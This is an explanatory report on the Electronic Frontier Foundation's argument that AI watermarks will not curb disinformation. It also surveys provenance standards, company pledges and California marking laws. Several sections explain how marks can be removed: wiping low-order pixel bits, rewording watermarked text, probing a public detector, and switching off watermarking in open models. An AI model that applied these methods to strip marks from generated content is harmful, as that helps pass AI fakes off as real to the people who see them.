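# The Electronic Frontier Foundation's case against AI watermarking as a remedy for disinformation

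## How AI content is marked, and what companies promised the White House in 2023

AI watermarking adds a pattern, usually one people cannot notice, to the images, sound or text that an AI system produces, so that a program can later recognize the material as AI-generated. In 2023 governments and AI companies began promoting watermarks and other marks of origin as a remedy for deepfakes and political disinformation. One critic was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that has defended civil liberties online since 1990. It brings lawsuits, lobbies legislators and writes privacy software.

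EFF objected that such marks would be easy to remove and would not stop disinformation. The objection applies more to some kinds of mark than to others, and readers can't reliably tell the kind from the word "watermark". Microsoft, for example, uses the word for a visible icon.

### One image, four kinds of mark

Someone might ask an image generator for a photograph of a flooded subway station and post the result online. The company that runs the generator can mark the picture with a visible label, metadata, an AI watermark, signed provenance or a combination of these.

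A visible label is a mark or notice that a person can see or hear. Microsoft's 365 office programs can put a small icon of the Copilot assistant or the words "AI-Generated" in a corner of an image. Anyone who looks at the flooded station can read the label without special software. Screenshots and uploads keep the label, but cropping the corner removes it. Social networks also show labels next to posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, may automatically label content that people make with its AI tools and share there. These labels are part of the platform's page, so they are lost when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere.

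Metadata is information that a file holds alongside the content, such as the date, device or software. The generator of the flooded station image could record its own name in the file as the software used. The entry isn't visible in the image, but anyone who has the original file can read it with an ordinary photo program. Anyone can also change or delete it, because nothing protects it. A screenshot is a new file and does not include the entry. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warns that platforms, editing tools and file conversions may also remove metadata.

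An AI watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it is a pattern of very slight changes to the pixels. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's SynthID. Viewers and ordinary photo programs cannot read the pattern. Only a matching detector can, usually with a key that the AI company holds. The pattern may survive a screenshot, because a screenshot copies the pixels, and it may also survive an upload.

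The companies differ on how well their watermarks survive editing. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says SynthID will usually remain after rescaling, recoloring or compression, but may be lost after many alterations. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Content Seal, the watermark in its image generator, "stays intact" through cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots. OpenAI, which puts SynthID in its own images, acknowledges that heavy cropping or compression can make a watermark undetectable. These statements all concern everyday handling and don't address deliberate removal, which was EFF's main concern.

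Signed provenance is metadata about a file's origin and edits, with a cryptographic signature that makes tampering detectable. Most large AI companies follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and records that follow it are known as Content Credentials. The record for the flooded station might list the company, the model and any later edits, and anyone with compatible software could read it. But the signature doesn't keep the record attached to the file. A screenshot removes the record, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing and changes of file format among the other causes of loss.

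Different platforms may therefore discard a mark on upload, keep it or turn it into a visible label. In March 2026 the online publication Indicator tested how social networks handle AI content. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled every image and video from OpenAI's models, according to *AI disclosure on social media*, a summary by IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Other platforms had significant gaps, and Instagram recognized only some of the images from Meta's own AI.

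OpenAI now puts both a watermark and Content Credentials in its images, reasoning that each makes up for a weakness in the other. The watermark can survive a screenshot but carries little information, whereas the signed Content Credentials can hold a detailed history but are easy to remove.

### How a C2PA record works

Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organizations founded C2PA in 2021. The coalition says it aims to provide an open standard that lets creators, publishers and consumers verify where digital content came from and what has happened to it since. The standard covers more than AI content, and camera makers and news organizations use it for ordinary photographs.

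A record begins with assertions, which are statements about the file, such as that an AI model created it or that an editor cropped it. The software computes a hash of each assertion and of the image. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different string. The software gathers these hashes into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that the signing company holds. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, which the software normally embeds in the image file. When a compatible program later edits the image, it adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as the history of an "ingredient."

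An early edition of the C2PA specification sets out the order of the checks. The verifying program finds the newest manifest and its claim, then tests the signature using the public key that matches the signer's private one. Next it checks the time stamp and whether anyone has revoked the signer's credential, then the assertions, the records of any ingredients and finally the image. If someone has repainted part of the flooded station since the signing, the image's hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and the check fails.

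A correct signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the record. A certificate connects that key to a name. The coalition uses X.509 certificates, which also secure websites and signed PDF files (C2PA, 2025). Certificate authorities issue them after checking the applicant's identity, and larger authorities vouch for smaller ones in a chain. The verifying program keeps a trust list, which C2PA defines as a list of the authorities that issue signing credentials for a given application. If a signature's chain does not lead back to an authority on the list, the program treats the signature as untrusted, even if it is mathematically correct.

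The certificate generally carries the name of the vendor rather than the photographer or artist, because the vendor whose software or hardware produced the record also signs it (Creator Assertions, *Identity Assertion*, 2024). That document, a supplement to the standard, defines an optional statement with which people can document their own part in the work. Privacy critics have worried about what such options might lead to.

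A valid signature shows who vouched for a record and that nobody has altered the record or the image since, but not that the record is true. A genuine photograph with perfect credentials can appear under a false caption. If somebody uses a camera that signs its pictures to photograph the AI-generated image of the flooded station on a good monitor, the new file will carry a valid camera signature. OpenAI cautions that its marks do not guarantee that content is accurate, unedited or in its proper context, and do not show how much of it the AI made. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that when people use the company's model, Claude, to translate or convert material they wrote themselves, which must be common, the output can still carry a mark.

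A failed check is weak evidence too. Google's software may reject a record because of a bug in the program that wrote it, because the record follows a version of the standard older than 2.2, or because the program is missing from C2PA's list of approved products. A person can innocently cause an error by editing a signed photograph in a program that does not update the record. A file with no mark may still come from an AI system, and OpenAI's checker reports no conclusion in that case. Google is less careful and tells users on its help page that an image without a SynthID watermark was not made or edited by Google's AI, even though it admits on the same page that repeated alterations can defeat detection.

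### The pledge of July 21, 2023

The White House left the choice among these techniques to the companies. On July 21, 2023, it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Most concern matters such as security and safety testing, but the fifth concerns marking. In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise mechanisms that let users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, "including robust provenance, watermarking, or both."

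Under the same heading, the companies also promised to develop tools or APIs (interfaces through which other programs can send requests) to determine whether content came from their own systems. The mark should identify the service or model, but it did not have to identify the user. The companies also promised to work with industry peers and standards bodies on a common technical framework.

The commitment covers only audio and visual content, not text, which was the main output of ChatGPT and Claude. It applies to models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 as the benchmark for images. It exempts content that people can readily tell from reality, as well as content designed to be recognizable as a company's AI, such as the default voices of AI assistants. Each company agreed to mark content only from systems it introduced after developing its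 watermarking system, which gave it some control over when the commitment took effect.

The commitments set no deadline or penalty, and they did not define "robust," the word that EFF's criticism most directly concerns. Under the "or both" wording, a company could choose provenance alone and argue that it had kept its promise with signed metadata that disappears in a screenshot.

Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). They included Adobe and Stability AI, which both make image generators. Apple signed in July 2024.

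On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that went further in one respect by including text in its definition of watermarking. It directed the Commerce Department to survey the standards and methods for authenticating content and for labeling and detecting AI output, and then to develop guidance. It also called for instructions to federal agencies on labeling their own material. The order did not require private companies to mark anything. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The voluntary pledge had no formal link to the order, and the companies had said they intended it to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

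### What the seven signatories had shipped by late 2026

Amazon marked the output of its image and video models and then retired the models. Images from Titan Image Generator carried both signed metadata and invisible watermarks by default, according to *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Amazon began adding Content Credentials to videos from a later model on June 17, 2025, according to AWS News' *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* (2025). But AWS's *Model lifecycle* lists end-of-life dates in June 2026 for the second version of Titan and in September 2026 for Nova Reel and the image model Nova Canvas. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that Amazon moved its resources to a single new model.

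Google has marked the most content. By May 2026, it had put SynthID in more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, by its own count (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). It began adding Content Credentials to images from its Nano Banana Pro model in November 2025, as it announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*.

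Inflection is hard to place on the same scale because its main product in 2023, the chatbot Pi, answered in text and preset voices, and the pledge covered neither.

A dash in the table means that the company pages discussed here describe no mark for that medium. For Inflection, it means there is no basis for a verdict.

| Company | Images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Content Credentials and AI watermark on Titan (end of life 2026) | — | Content Credentials on Nova Reel 1.1 (end of life 2026) |
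| Anthropic | Content Credentials on supported image files | — | — |
| Google | SynthID watermark; Content Credentials on some images | SynthID watermark | SynthID watermark |
| Inflection | — | — | — |
| Meta | Content Seal watermark; visible labels on some posts | — | Content Seal promised "soon" in July 2026; visible labels on some posts |
| Microsoft (Microsoft 365 only) | Metadata; optional visible label | Metadata; optional spoken notice | Metadata; optional visible label |
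| OpenAI | Content Credentials and SynthID watermark | SynthID watermark | Content Credentials and visible label on Sora (discontinued) |

The companies most clearly kept their promise to work on a common framework. Google and OpenAI sit on C2PA's steering committee, Microsoft helped found the coalition, Meta takes part in it, and Amazon and Anthropic have adopted its standard. OpenAI also uses a competitor's watermark. The companies have also kept the promise about identifiers, at least where they give details. Amazon's metadata identifies the model and the platform, while OpenAI and Anthropic say their marks contain no information about the user.

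Google and OpenAI kept the promise to mark images, audio and video, although OpenAI extended SynthID to its audio only on July 31, 2026, three years after the pledge. Amazon kept it for images and video for as long as it offered those models. Meta has kept it in part; it puts an invisible watermark on images but only plans to mark video. Microsoft has also kept it in part. Its office programs always add metadata, but they add more noticeable labels only if the user or the user's organization turns them on, and these programs are only part of what Microsoft sells. Anthropic's signed image files meet the "provenance" half of the pledge's wording.

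Detection tools arrived late. Google launched a portal for its SynthID detector in 2025, testing it with journalists before opening it to everyone (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*). OpenAI previewed a public checker for images in May 2026. Anthropic offers one for files (Anthropic, *Check if a file was made with Claude*). Meta's detector is still a "research demo" (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*), so Meta has only partly met this commitment. Strictly, the pledge did not require companies to make any of these tools public.

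No one can judge whether the marks are "robust", as the companies pledged, because the signatories never agreed on a test. It is also unclear how much the pledge influenced the companies' use of marks. Several of the newest measures appeared in the months when European Union rules on marking AI content were taking effect, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the accompanying code of practice. OpenAI cites EU law as its reason for watermarking text but not for marking images and audio, and it began adding Content Credentials to images in 2024.

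## EFF's argument that watermarks will not stop disinformation, 2023 to 2024

EFF doubted watermarks before the companies made their pledge. In *Generative AI Policy Must Be Precise, Careful, and Practical* (2023), EFF put seven questions to legislators who wanted to regulate generative AI. It was responding to proposals that would have required AI developers and users to watermark what they produce. EFF lists its posts from newest to oldest, and this one appears just below a message for the organization's 33rd anniversary on July 10, 2023. EFF therefore published it by that day, at least 11 days before the White House announcement.

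The sixth question was whether a law would reduce the harm it targets. For watermarks, EFF's answer depended on whether the mark was advisory, meant to inform honest people, or adversarial, meant to survive attempts to remove it. Its example of an advisory mark was the few colored squares that OpenAI's DALL-E put in the corner of its images, which could keep someone from mistakenly passing on an AI picture as a photograph. EFF expected the squares to do little against serious fraudsters, who could crop them out, and wrote that adversarial marks had "almost always been defeated in practice."

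EFF did not name any of those defeats, so its appeal to history is hard to check. The distinction is still useful because it concerns purpose rather than technique. A hidden pattern such as SynthID can also be advisory if a social network reads it and shows a label to people who don't wish to deceive anyone, even if experts know how to erase it. The White House pledge did not specify which of the two purposes it meant, though the word "robust" suggests the harder one.

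EFF proposed its alternative under its first question, whether a new law is necessary at all. It suggested that legislators worried about misinformation might start by giving more resources to enforcing existing laws on fraud and defamation, which courts have spent decades balancing against free expression. EFF's *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a brief for Congress from the same summer, does not mention watermarks but applies this approach to AI in general, favoring regulation of particular uses rather than the technology.

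Existing law leaves gaps. An AI picture of a flooded subway station may frighten thousands of people without defaming anyone or costing them money. If a foreign government spreads it, American courts can do little. Lawmakers could reasonably want another remedy, but EFF argued that watermarks were a poor candidate.

### What an image watermark has to survive

EFF published its full technical case, *AI Watermarking Won't Curb Disinformation*, on January 5, 2024. Its author was Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, an EFF technologist who had earlier worked on spam detection at Twitter. He began by arguing that a useful mark for AI images must be inconspicuous and remain detectable after cropping, rotation and other edits. A stock photo agency can print its name across a sample because it wants the sample to be useless until someone pays, but an AI company's customers want to use the picture. The two requirements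 conflict because a designer can often make a mark sturdier by changing the pixels more, but people then begin to notice it.

His example of an inconspicuous change was a pair of green squares that look identical but have different color codes, #93c47d and #93c57d. Each code consists of three base-16 numbers, for red, green and blue. Only the green number differs. It is c4 (196, or 11000100 in binary) in the first code and c5 (197, or 11000101) in the second, so the colors differ only in the last bit of that number. A watermarking program could set the last bits across an image to follow a pattern, and a detector could look for that pattern.

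If the pattern repeats across the whole image, a cropped piece still contains it. Rotating or resizing does more damage, because the editing program calculates new pixels from the old ones, which scrambles the last bits. Hoffman-Andrews acknowledged that better schemes survive a wider range of ordinary edits.

Designers can protect a watermark against ordinary edits more easily than against deliberate removal because they know the ordinary edits in advance. They can crop, rotate and compress thousands of marked images and adjust the scheme until the mark survives. An opponent chooses the edit after learning how the mark works. Hoffman-Andrews pointed out that an opponent can remove the one-bit mark by setting all the last bits to 0, to random values or to values predicted from neighboring pixels. This erases the pattern without visibly changing the picture. In a 2024 episode of EFF's podcast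 *How to Fix the Internet*, he added that it would not be hard to write a program that strips marks automatically. Other people could then use the program without knowing how to remove the marks themselves.

The one-bit example does not prove as much as the post's title claims. It uses close to the weakest hidden mark possible, and wiping the last bits does not affect schemes that don't depend on them. Stronger designs already existed. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a guide the Brookings Institution published the day before EFF's post, described "tree-ring" watermarks from the University of Maryland. These put a pattern into the random noise an image generator starts from, so the mark influences the whole picture. Cropping, blurring and rotation do not easily damage it, and an attacker without access to the model has trouble guessing what to change.

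But Srinivasan also reported that researchers at Duke University had fooled another advanced type of detector with pixel changes too small to see. The evidence at the start of 2024 favored EFF's position but did not settle the question. Hoffman-Andrews's conclusion was more cautious than his article's title. He wrote that research into adversarial watermarks was only beginning, with no strong reason to expect success and some good reasons to expect failure.

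### Marking real photographs instead

Hoffman-Andrews compared AI watermarks with the opposite approach, which is to mark photographs as they come from the camera. EFF calls this "content authenticity," and it uses signed provenance. He thought it more workable because nobody has an incentive to remove the mark. Publishers want to keep a record that helps to show their pictures are real. EFF's comparison of the two comes to this:

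| Kind of image | If AI companies add watermarks | If cameras sign their photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Made by AI | Has a mark | No mark |
| Taken with a participating camera | No mark | Has a mark |
| Any other | No mark | No mark |

Most images on the internet have no mark, so the lack of one does not tell a viewer whether a picture is real. Hoffman-Andrews expected that most cameras would never sign their photographs. He also called signing "fiendishly complicated," since every program that edits a signed photograph has to keep the chain of records intact.

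Some people do have a reason to remove a camera's record. For example, someone who reposts a genuine photograph of an old flood as news of today's storm would want to remove the date.

The table's top right cell is a bigger problem. It treats signed provenance as a mark for camera images only, although the White House pledge had already allowed companies to use it for AI content, and several have done so. People who pass off AI images as real have a reason to remove the record that a news agency would want to keep, and they can do so with a screenshot. Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory made the same point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), writing that C2PA has many valuable uses but that bad actors can remove its metadata. EFF's more favorable view of signed provenance therefore does not extend to AI output.

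### Why text is harder

Many pixels in an image can be changed without anyone noticing, but with text, as Srinivasan put it, "what you read is all there is." Hoffman-Andrews described a method in which the AI slightly favors certain words, so that a program with a list of those words can recognize its style. He compared this to identifying who wrote the disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers* from Hamilton's and Madison's habitual word choices, though neither man was rewriting his essays to defeat the analysis.

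Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, had worked out a method of this kind. The detector counts the favored words and calculates a score:

z = (s − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of words in the text, s is the number of favored words among them, and γ is the favored share of the vocabulary. The score measures, in standard deviations, how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. (Real systems count tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

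If the list of favored words contains half of all words, an ordinary 200-word text will include about 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A watermarked text with 140 favored words is 40 above the average, or 5.7 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce such a result about once in 100 million texts, so it is strong evidence of a watermark.

Now someone replaces 60% of the words with unmarked ones. Of the 80 original words that remain, 70%, or 56, are favored. About half of the 120 new words, or 60, will also be favored by chance. The total is 116, and the score falls to 2.3. More than 1% of ordinary texts would score that high by chance. Srinivasan thought even a 1% false alarm rate was unlikely to be good enough for many purposes, including spam detection and education.

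Rewording can do more damage to Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method, because its list of favored words changes depending on the words just before. This makes the list harder for outsiders to learn, but replacing one word also spoils the check on the next. If the list depends on a single preceding word and someone replaces 60% of the words at random, only 16% of the words survive along with the word before them. The expected count drops to about 106 and the score to 0.9. Real rewording tends to leave some phrases whole, so the loss would usually be smaller.

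One reply to EFF is that watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts, since the score grows with the square root of the length. If someone replaced 60% of an 800-word text in the simplified example, it would still contain about 464 favored words, compared with the 400 expected by chance, and it would score 4.5. The follow-up study *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that a detector given about 800 tokens could still recognize marked text after people had heavily paraphrased it.

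Other designs tolerate editing better. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) matched text against a secret sequence of random numbers. With two of their three models, they could detect the mark in 35 tokens even after random edits to 40 to 50% of them, at a false alarm rate of 1%. The third model, Alpaca-7B, gave more predictable answers, which left less room for the mark. They could detect it in only about a quarter of that model's answers, typically about 100 tokens long, and some automated paraphrasing weakened it further.

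Hoffman-Andrews had claimed that "some amount of rewording" was likely to defeat any mark based on word choice. That amount may be large for a long essay, but a 30-word social media post with the same 70% share of favored words would score only 2.2 even without editing. Developers can strengthen the signal by favoring the listed words more heavily, though this can also make the writing worse. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached average scores above 5 in as few as 35 tokens with a search method that finds more of the listed words.

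Hoffman-Andrews pointed out that a second AI could do the rewording, even one less capable than the first, as long as it was not subject to a watermarking requirement. That condition was easy to meet in January 2024 because, as he noted, AI companies were not marking text. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but chose not to deploy it at that time. According to Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, the company's stated reasons included how easily people could remove it, the risk of false alarms, and the stigma for non-native speakers who use AI legitimately. EFF also argued that watermarks were easy to remove.

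Watermarked text has since become more common. Google extended SynthID to its Gemini chatbot in May 2024, the Columbia Journalism Review reported that year. Practical Ecommerce reports that Anthropic has adopted Google's text watermarking method because of European rules. Rewording text with one of these chatbots may only replace one company's watermark with another's, so someone who wants unwatermarked text now has more reason to use an open model, which they can download and run themselves.

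### Who gets to use the detector

A watermark is useful only if someone can check for it, and Hoffman-Andrews saw problems with both public and secret detectors. If the detector is public, a person who wants to remove the mark can keep editing and testing until the detector finds nothing. A secret detector means that every request has to go to the company that made the mark. People might have to hand over private messages to have them checked, and a social network that wanted to label AI posts automatically would have to send every post to the big AI companies.

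A public detector would make the watermark in the 200-word example easier to remove. Suppose the detector reports a watermark at any score of 4 or more, which requires at least 129 favored words. Someone who rewords blindly has to replace about 60 words to reduce the number of favored words from 140 to 128, because half of the replacements are favored too. Someone who can see the score after each change can keep only the changes that lower it, and needs 12 of those.

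Srinivasan agreed that trial and error could defeat a public detector, but suggested that a trusted organization, perhaps modeled on the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, could keep a register of marked models and run the detectors itself. It could charge for each query to make repeated testing expensive. AI companies might also license their detectors to large platforms, which could then check posts on their own computers. EFF did not discuss licensing. These arrangements would help social networks more than the public, and the query fee may put off a reader who wants to check one picture.

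Companies were slow to open their detectors. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks, and only Amazon offered a public detector. More image checkers have opened since, but the problem EFF raised remains for text. According to Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), only Anthropic can check for the mark in Claude's writing, because each company holds its own secret key. A teacher with a suspicious essay would need every company to check it.

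Without watermarks, people have to identify AI-generated text with programs that guess from style alone. Hoffman-Andrews called services such as GPTZero and TurnItIn "so inaccurate as to be dangerous" and noted that they had led to false charges of plagiarism. Their inaccuracy supports the case for watermarks as much as the case against them. Scientific American's *Tech Companies’ New Favorite Solution for the AI Content Crisis Isn’t Enough* describes tests in which many detectors were about as accurate as a coin flip. In it, Florian Kerschbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, calls watermarking "one of the few technical alternatives that we have," but warns that nobody can predict how reliable it will become.

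### States and other users of unmarked models

Finally, Hoffman-Andrews argues that governments can develop their own generative AI, and that one running a disinformation campaign is unlikely to watermark its output. Watermarking every commercial product would not help against such a campaign, even if the watermarks were impossible to remove.

The argument applies to many people besides governments, because anyone with a suitable computer can run an open model. Klyman and DiResta noted that changing one line of code turns off the watermark in Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. They also warned, as EFF's post had not, that once people expect marks on AI images, an unmarked fake looks more convincing, and that propagandists can add false marks to pictures of real events so that viewers dismiss them. On the podcast later that year, Cindy Cohn, EFF's executive director, raised the problem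 of false marks.

Srinivasan was more hopeful about watermarks than EFF but shared its doubts about using them against disinformation. Srinivasan thought watermarks would be of limited use in high-stakes settings that call for quick decisions, such as elections and disasters, because malicious people could deliberately choose unmarked models. Srinivasan also cited scholars who think that producing fakes was never the main obstacle for disinformation, since Photoshop has been around for years, and that getting them in front of people is harder. If they are right, even reliably identifying AI-generated pictures would do little to stop a disinformation campaign.

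### What a removable mark can still do

EFF granted in both posts that marks can help people who share AI content honestly. If someone makes the flooded subway picture as a joke, a stranger who sees it several reposts later can learn from the mark that it was made with AI. This works only if the first person leaves the mark in place. A deceiver has to remove it only once, and everyone who then shares the picture in good faith is sharing an unmarked copy.

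Srinivasan's defense of watermarks focused on people who are neither jokers nor state propagandists but might deceive others if it took no effort. The realistic aim, in this view, is to make evasion harder for all but the most sophisticated, so that most AI content is identifiable. Klyman and DiResta also thought watermarks worth pursuing, because friction for the average user would probably reduce the volume of manipulative content, though it would barely deter skilled adversaries. EFF had asked in 2023 about "serious harms by motivated people," and a watermark can fail to prevent those harms while still reducing the number of casual fakes.

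On the podcast, Hoffman-Andrews doubted that it would do even this much. His example was a popular kind of Facebook post showing a man beside a wooden dog he had supposedly carved with a chainsaw. Most of these pictures were AI-generated, and some imitated a photograph of a real carving without crediting the carver. People who post for likes already cut cartoonists' signatures out of drawings, he said, and would likely find a way to strip watermarks too.

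That is plausible if someone offers a free removal tool and if labels reduce these posters' clicks enough to make them bother using it. Cropping out a signature takes no special software, whereas removing a hidden pattern requires knowing that it exists and finding a program to do it. Neither Hoffman-Andrews nor the defenders of watermarks gave figures on how many casual posters would go to that trouble.

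## Anonymity and free expression when marking becomes compulsory

In 2023 and 2024, EFF argued mainly that deceivers would remove AI watermarks. A mark that stays in place can also reveal information about honest people, who have less chance of avoiding it once the law requires it. EFF had dealt with hidden marks of this kind in color printers almost two decades earlier.

### Printer dots and EFF's later statements

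In 2005 a team led by EFF decoded yellow dots that some color laser printers hide on every page. The dots are less than a millimeter across, and people need a blue light, a magnifying glass or a microscope to see the pattern. The technologist Seth Schoen, an intern and two volunteers compared the dots on test pages from EFF supporters until they could read those from Xerox's DocuColor printers. According to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the pattern recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

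The US Secret Service admitted that the tracking dots were part of a deal with selected manufacturers, ostensibly to catch counterfeiters. Xerox had indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code, but EFF's volunteers showed that this was wrong. EFF warned that no law stopped the government from using the dots for other purposes. Its attorney Lee Tien said they made it easier for governments to find dissenters, such as those who produced underground pamphlets in the Soviet Union. EFF later called the dots an "end run" around the right to anonymous speech and said they also put labor organizers and whistleblowers at risk.

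A shop's or an employer's records may connect a printer's serial number to a name. AI marks could work the same way, depending on what they contain. A watermark that records only that a certain company's AI made a picture contains no information about the user. But if each picture has its own number and the company records which account produced it, anyone who obtains those records can find the user. This comparison is not EFF's, as its posts on AI watermarks do not mention the printers.

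In 2024, EFF objected to detectors on privacy grounds, warning that people might have to share private messages with an AI company to have them checked. Its free speech objection, from 2023, was to central control of generative AI. EFF wrote that Americans would not tolerate a law letting the government control access to printing presses, and that they should also worry about any central authority with such power over generative AI. It added that policing the development of open-source AI might violate the First Amendment, because US courts have long treated computer code as speech. EFF did not argue that a compulsory watermark would force anyone to speak.

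EFF has said little about marking since. In 2025, summarizing its comments on the Trump administration's planned AI strategy, EFF described technical requirements such as watermarking as "riddled with practical points of failure," repeating its doubts about their effectiveness. Hoffman-Andrews, who wrote the 2024 post, and three others wrote *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026). They welcomed the order as a start to a public dialogue but considered biased algorithmic decisions a more immediate concern than rogue superintelligence. EFF has taken no prominent position on the European Union's marking rules of August 2026.

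### From a pledge to law in California

California legislators began turning the companies' voluntary promises into duties in 2024. The most ambitious bill was AB 3211, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. An analysis of the April version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), lists requirements that went far beyond the White House pledge:

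- AI providers would have had to put "maximally indelible" watermarks in text as well as images, audio and video.
- Camera makers would have had to offer an optional mark that included the user's name.
- Nobody could have distributed tools for removing watermarks, or open-source AI systems whose watermarking users could remove.
- Social networks would have had to disable the accounts of people who posted inauthentic content without disclosing it.

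AB 3211's rule on open-source systems came close to what EFF had worried about the year before. Because users can easily turn off Stable Diffusion's watermark, the bill would apparently have outlawed distributing that generator in its existing form. OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft backed a later version, but it died on the Senate floor.

A narrower bill, SB 942 by Senator Josh Becker, became law the same year as the California AI Transparency Act. It required providers of image, audio and video generators with more than one million monthly users to embed a hidden mark, offer users a visible label and supply a free detector. It did not cover text. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that AB 853, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, postponed these duties from January 2026 to August 2, 2026, and added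 new ones for other businesses.

The August start held. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) confirms that the first requirements took effect on August 2. Eight weeks later, on September 30, the state rewrote them through another Becker bill, SB 1000, which took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it removed the one-million-user threshold, so the law now covers small developers too, and it dropped the duty to offer a visible label. The duties now stand as follows:

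| Who | From | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI providers | August 2, 2026; revised September 30, 2026 | Embed a hidden mark in images, audio and video; provide a free tool for checking it |
| Platforms with over two million monthly users | January 1, 2027 | Detect records of origin, tell users when they exist and let users inspect them |
| Websites that offer AI models for download | January 1, 2027 | Not knowingly offer a model that fails to add the required marks |
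| Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Devices first produced for sale from January 1, 2028 | Embed a hidden mark by default; give users an option over its inclusion |

Violations by providers, platforms and device makers cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a new violation.

The hidden mark for AI content must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a "unique identifier," according to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), a California news organization. It must also show whether the AI created the content or altered it. EFF found a date, a time and an identifying number in the printer dots as well. The statute does not specify what the identifier must refer to, and it does not expressly stop a company from recording which account produced the content.

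The law does protect users in other ways. Providers may not demand more personal information for access to their AI systems or checking tools than the law strictly requires. The same limit applies to the personal information they keep from files that people submit for checking. These rules address part of EFF's worry about detectors, although people may still have to send a private picture to a company to have it checked. The law does not cover text, so these protections do not extend to private text messages.

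SB 1000 also closed a gap in the earlier law, which barred detectors from revealing "personal provenance data" but excluded anything in a digital signature from that definition. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) notes that AB 853 defined a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the information. A detector could therefore have revealed a user's name if it was part of the signature. Detectors must now withhold all personal information unless the person has expressly agreed to include it.

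Politicians have sometimes promised more disclosure than the law requires. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026) said that people would learn where content came from and, "in many cases, who created it." The senator's office also expected cameras to record where a picture was taken. But the hidden mark for AI content names the company, and the camera mark covers only the manufacturer, the device, and the date and time.

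A mark can reveal something private without containing a name. Some people with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy speak through AI voice tools. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, told legislators that marking this speech could misrepresent it as synthetic and disclose the speaker's disability. Senator Becker feared that a full exemption would give deceivers a way around the law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), Becker first proposed that the mark include a statement of whether the system was designed mainly as assistive technology. This would correct the impression that a machine had composed the words, but it would make the disability easier to infer. The final law only postpones the problem, because it exempts such systems until January 1, 2029, and then requires the statement.

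### The compelled-speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, applies this principle to AI marks in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*. It argues that the government generally may not compel a statement, whether an opinion, a fact "or even just metadata." FIRE has also testified against a Washington State bill that, much like SB 942, would require a hidden mark and a detector.

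FIRE relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case about a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content. A federal appeals court held that the law was probably unconstitutional, even though transparency was a legitimate aim. The case suggests that a company can object to being forced to disclose even its own practices.

An exception for commercial speech lets the government require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts so that customers aren't deceived. A court has allowed country-of-origin labels on meat on this basis. A defender of California's law could describe a hidden mark as a similar label on a company's product. FIRE replies that the exception covers speech proposing a commercial transaction, whereas the AI bills cover almost everything people make with the software. A user's political cartoon doesn't offer anything for sale. The dispute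 depends partly on whether a court views the marked image as the company's product or as the user's expression.

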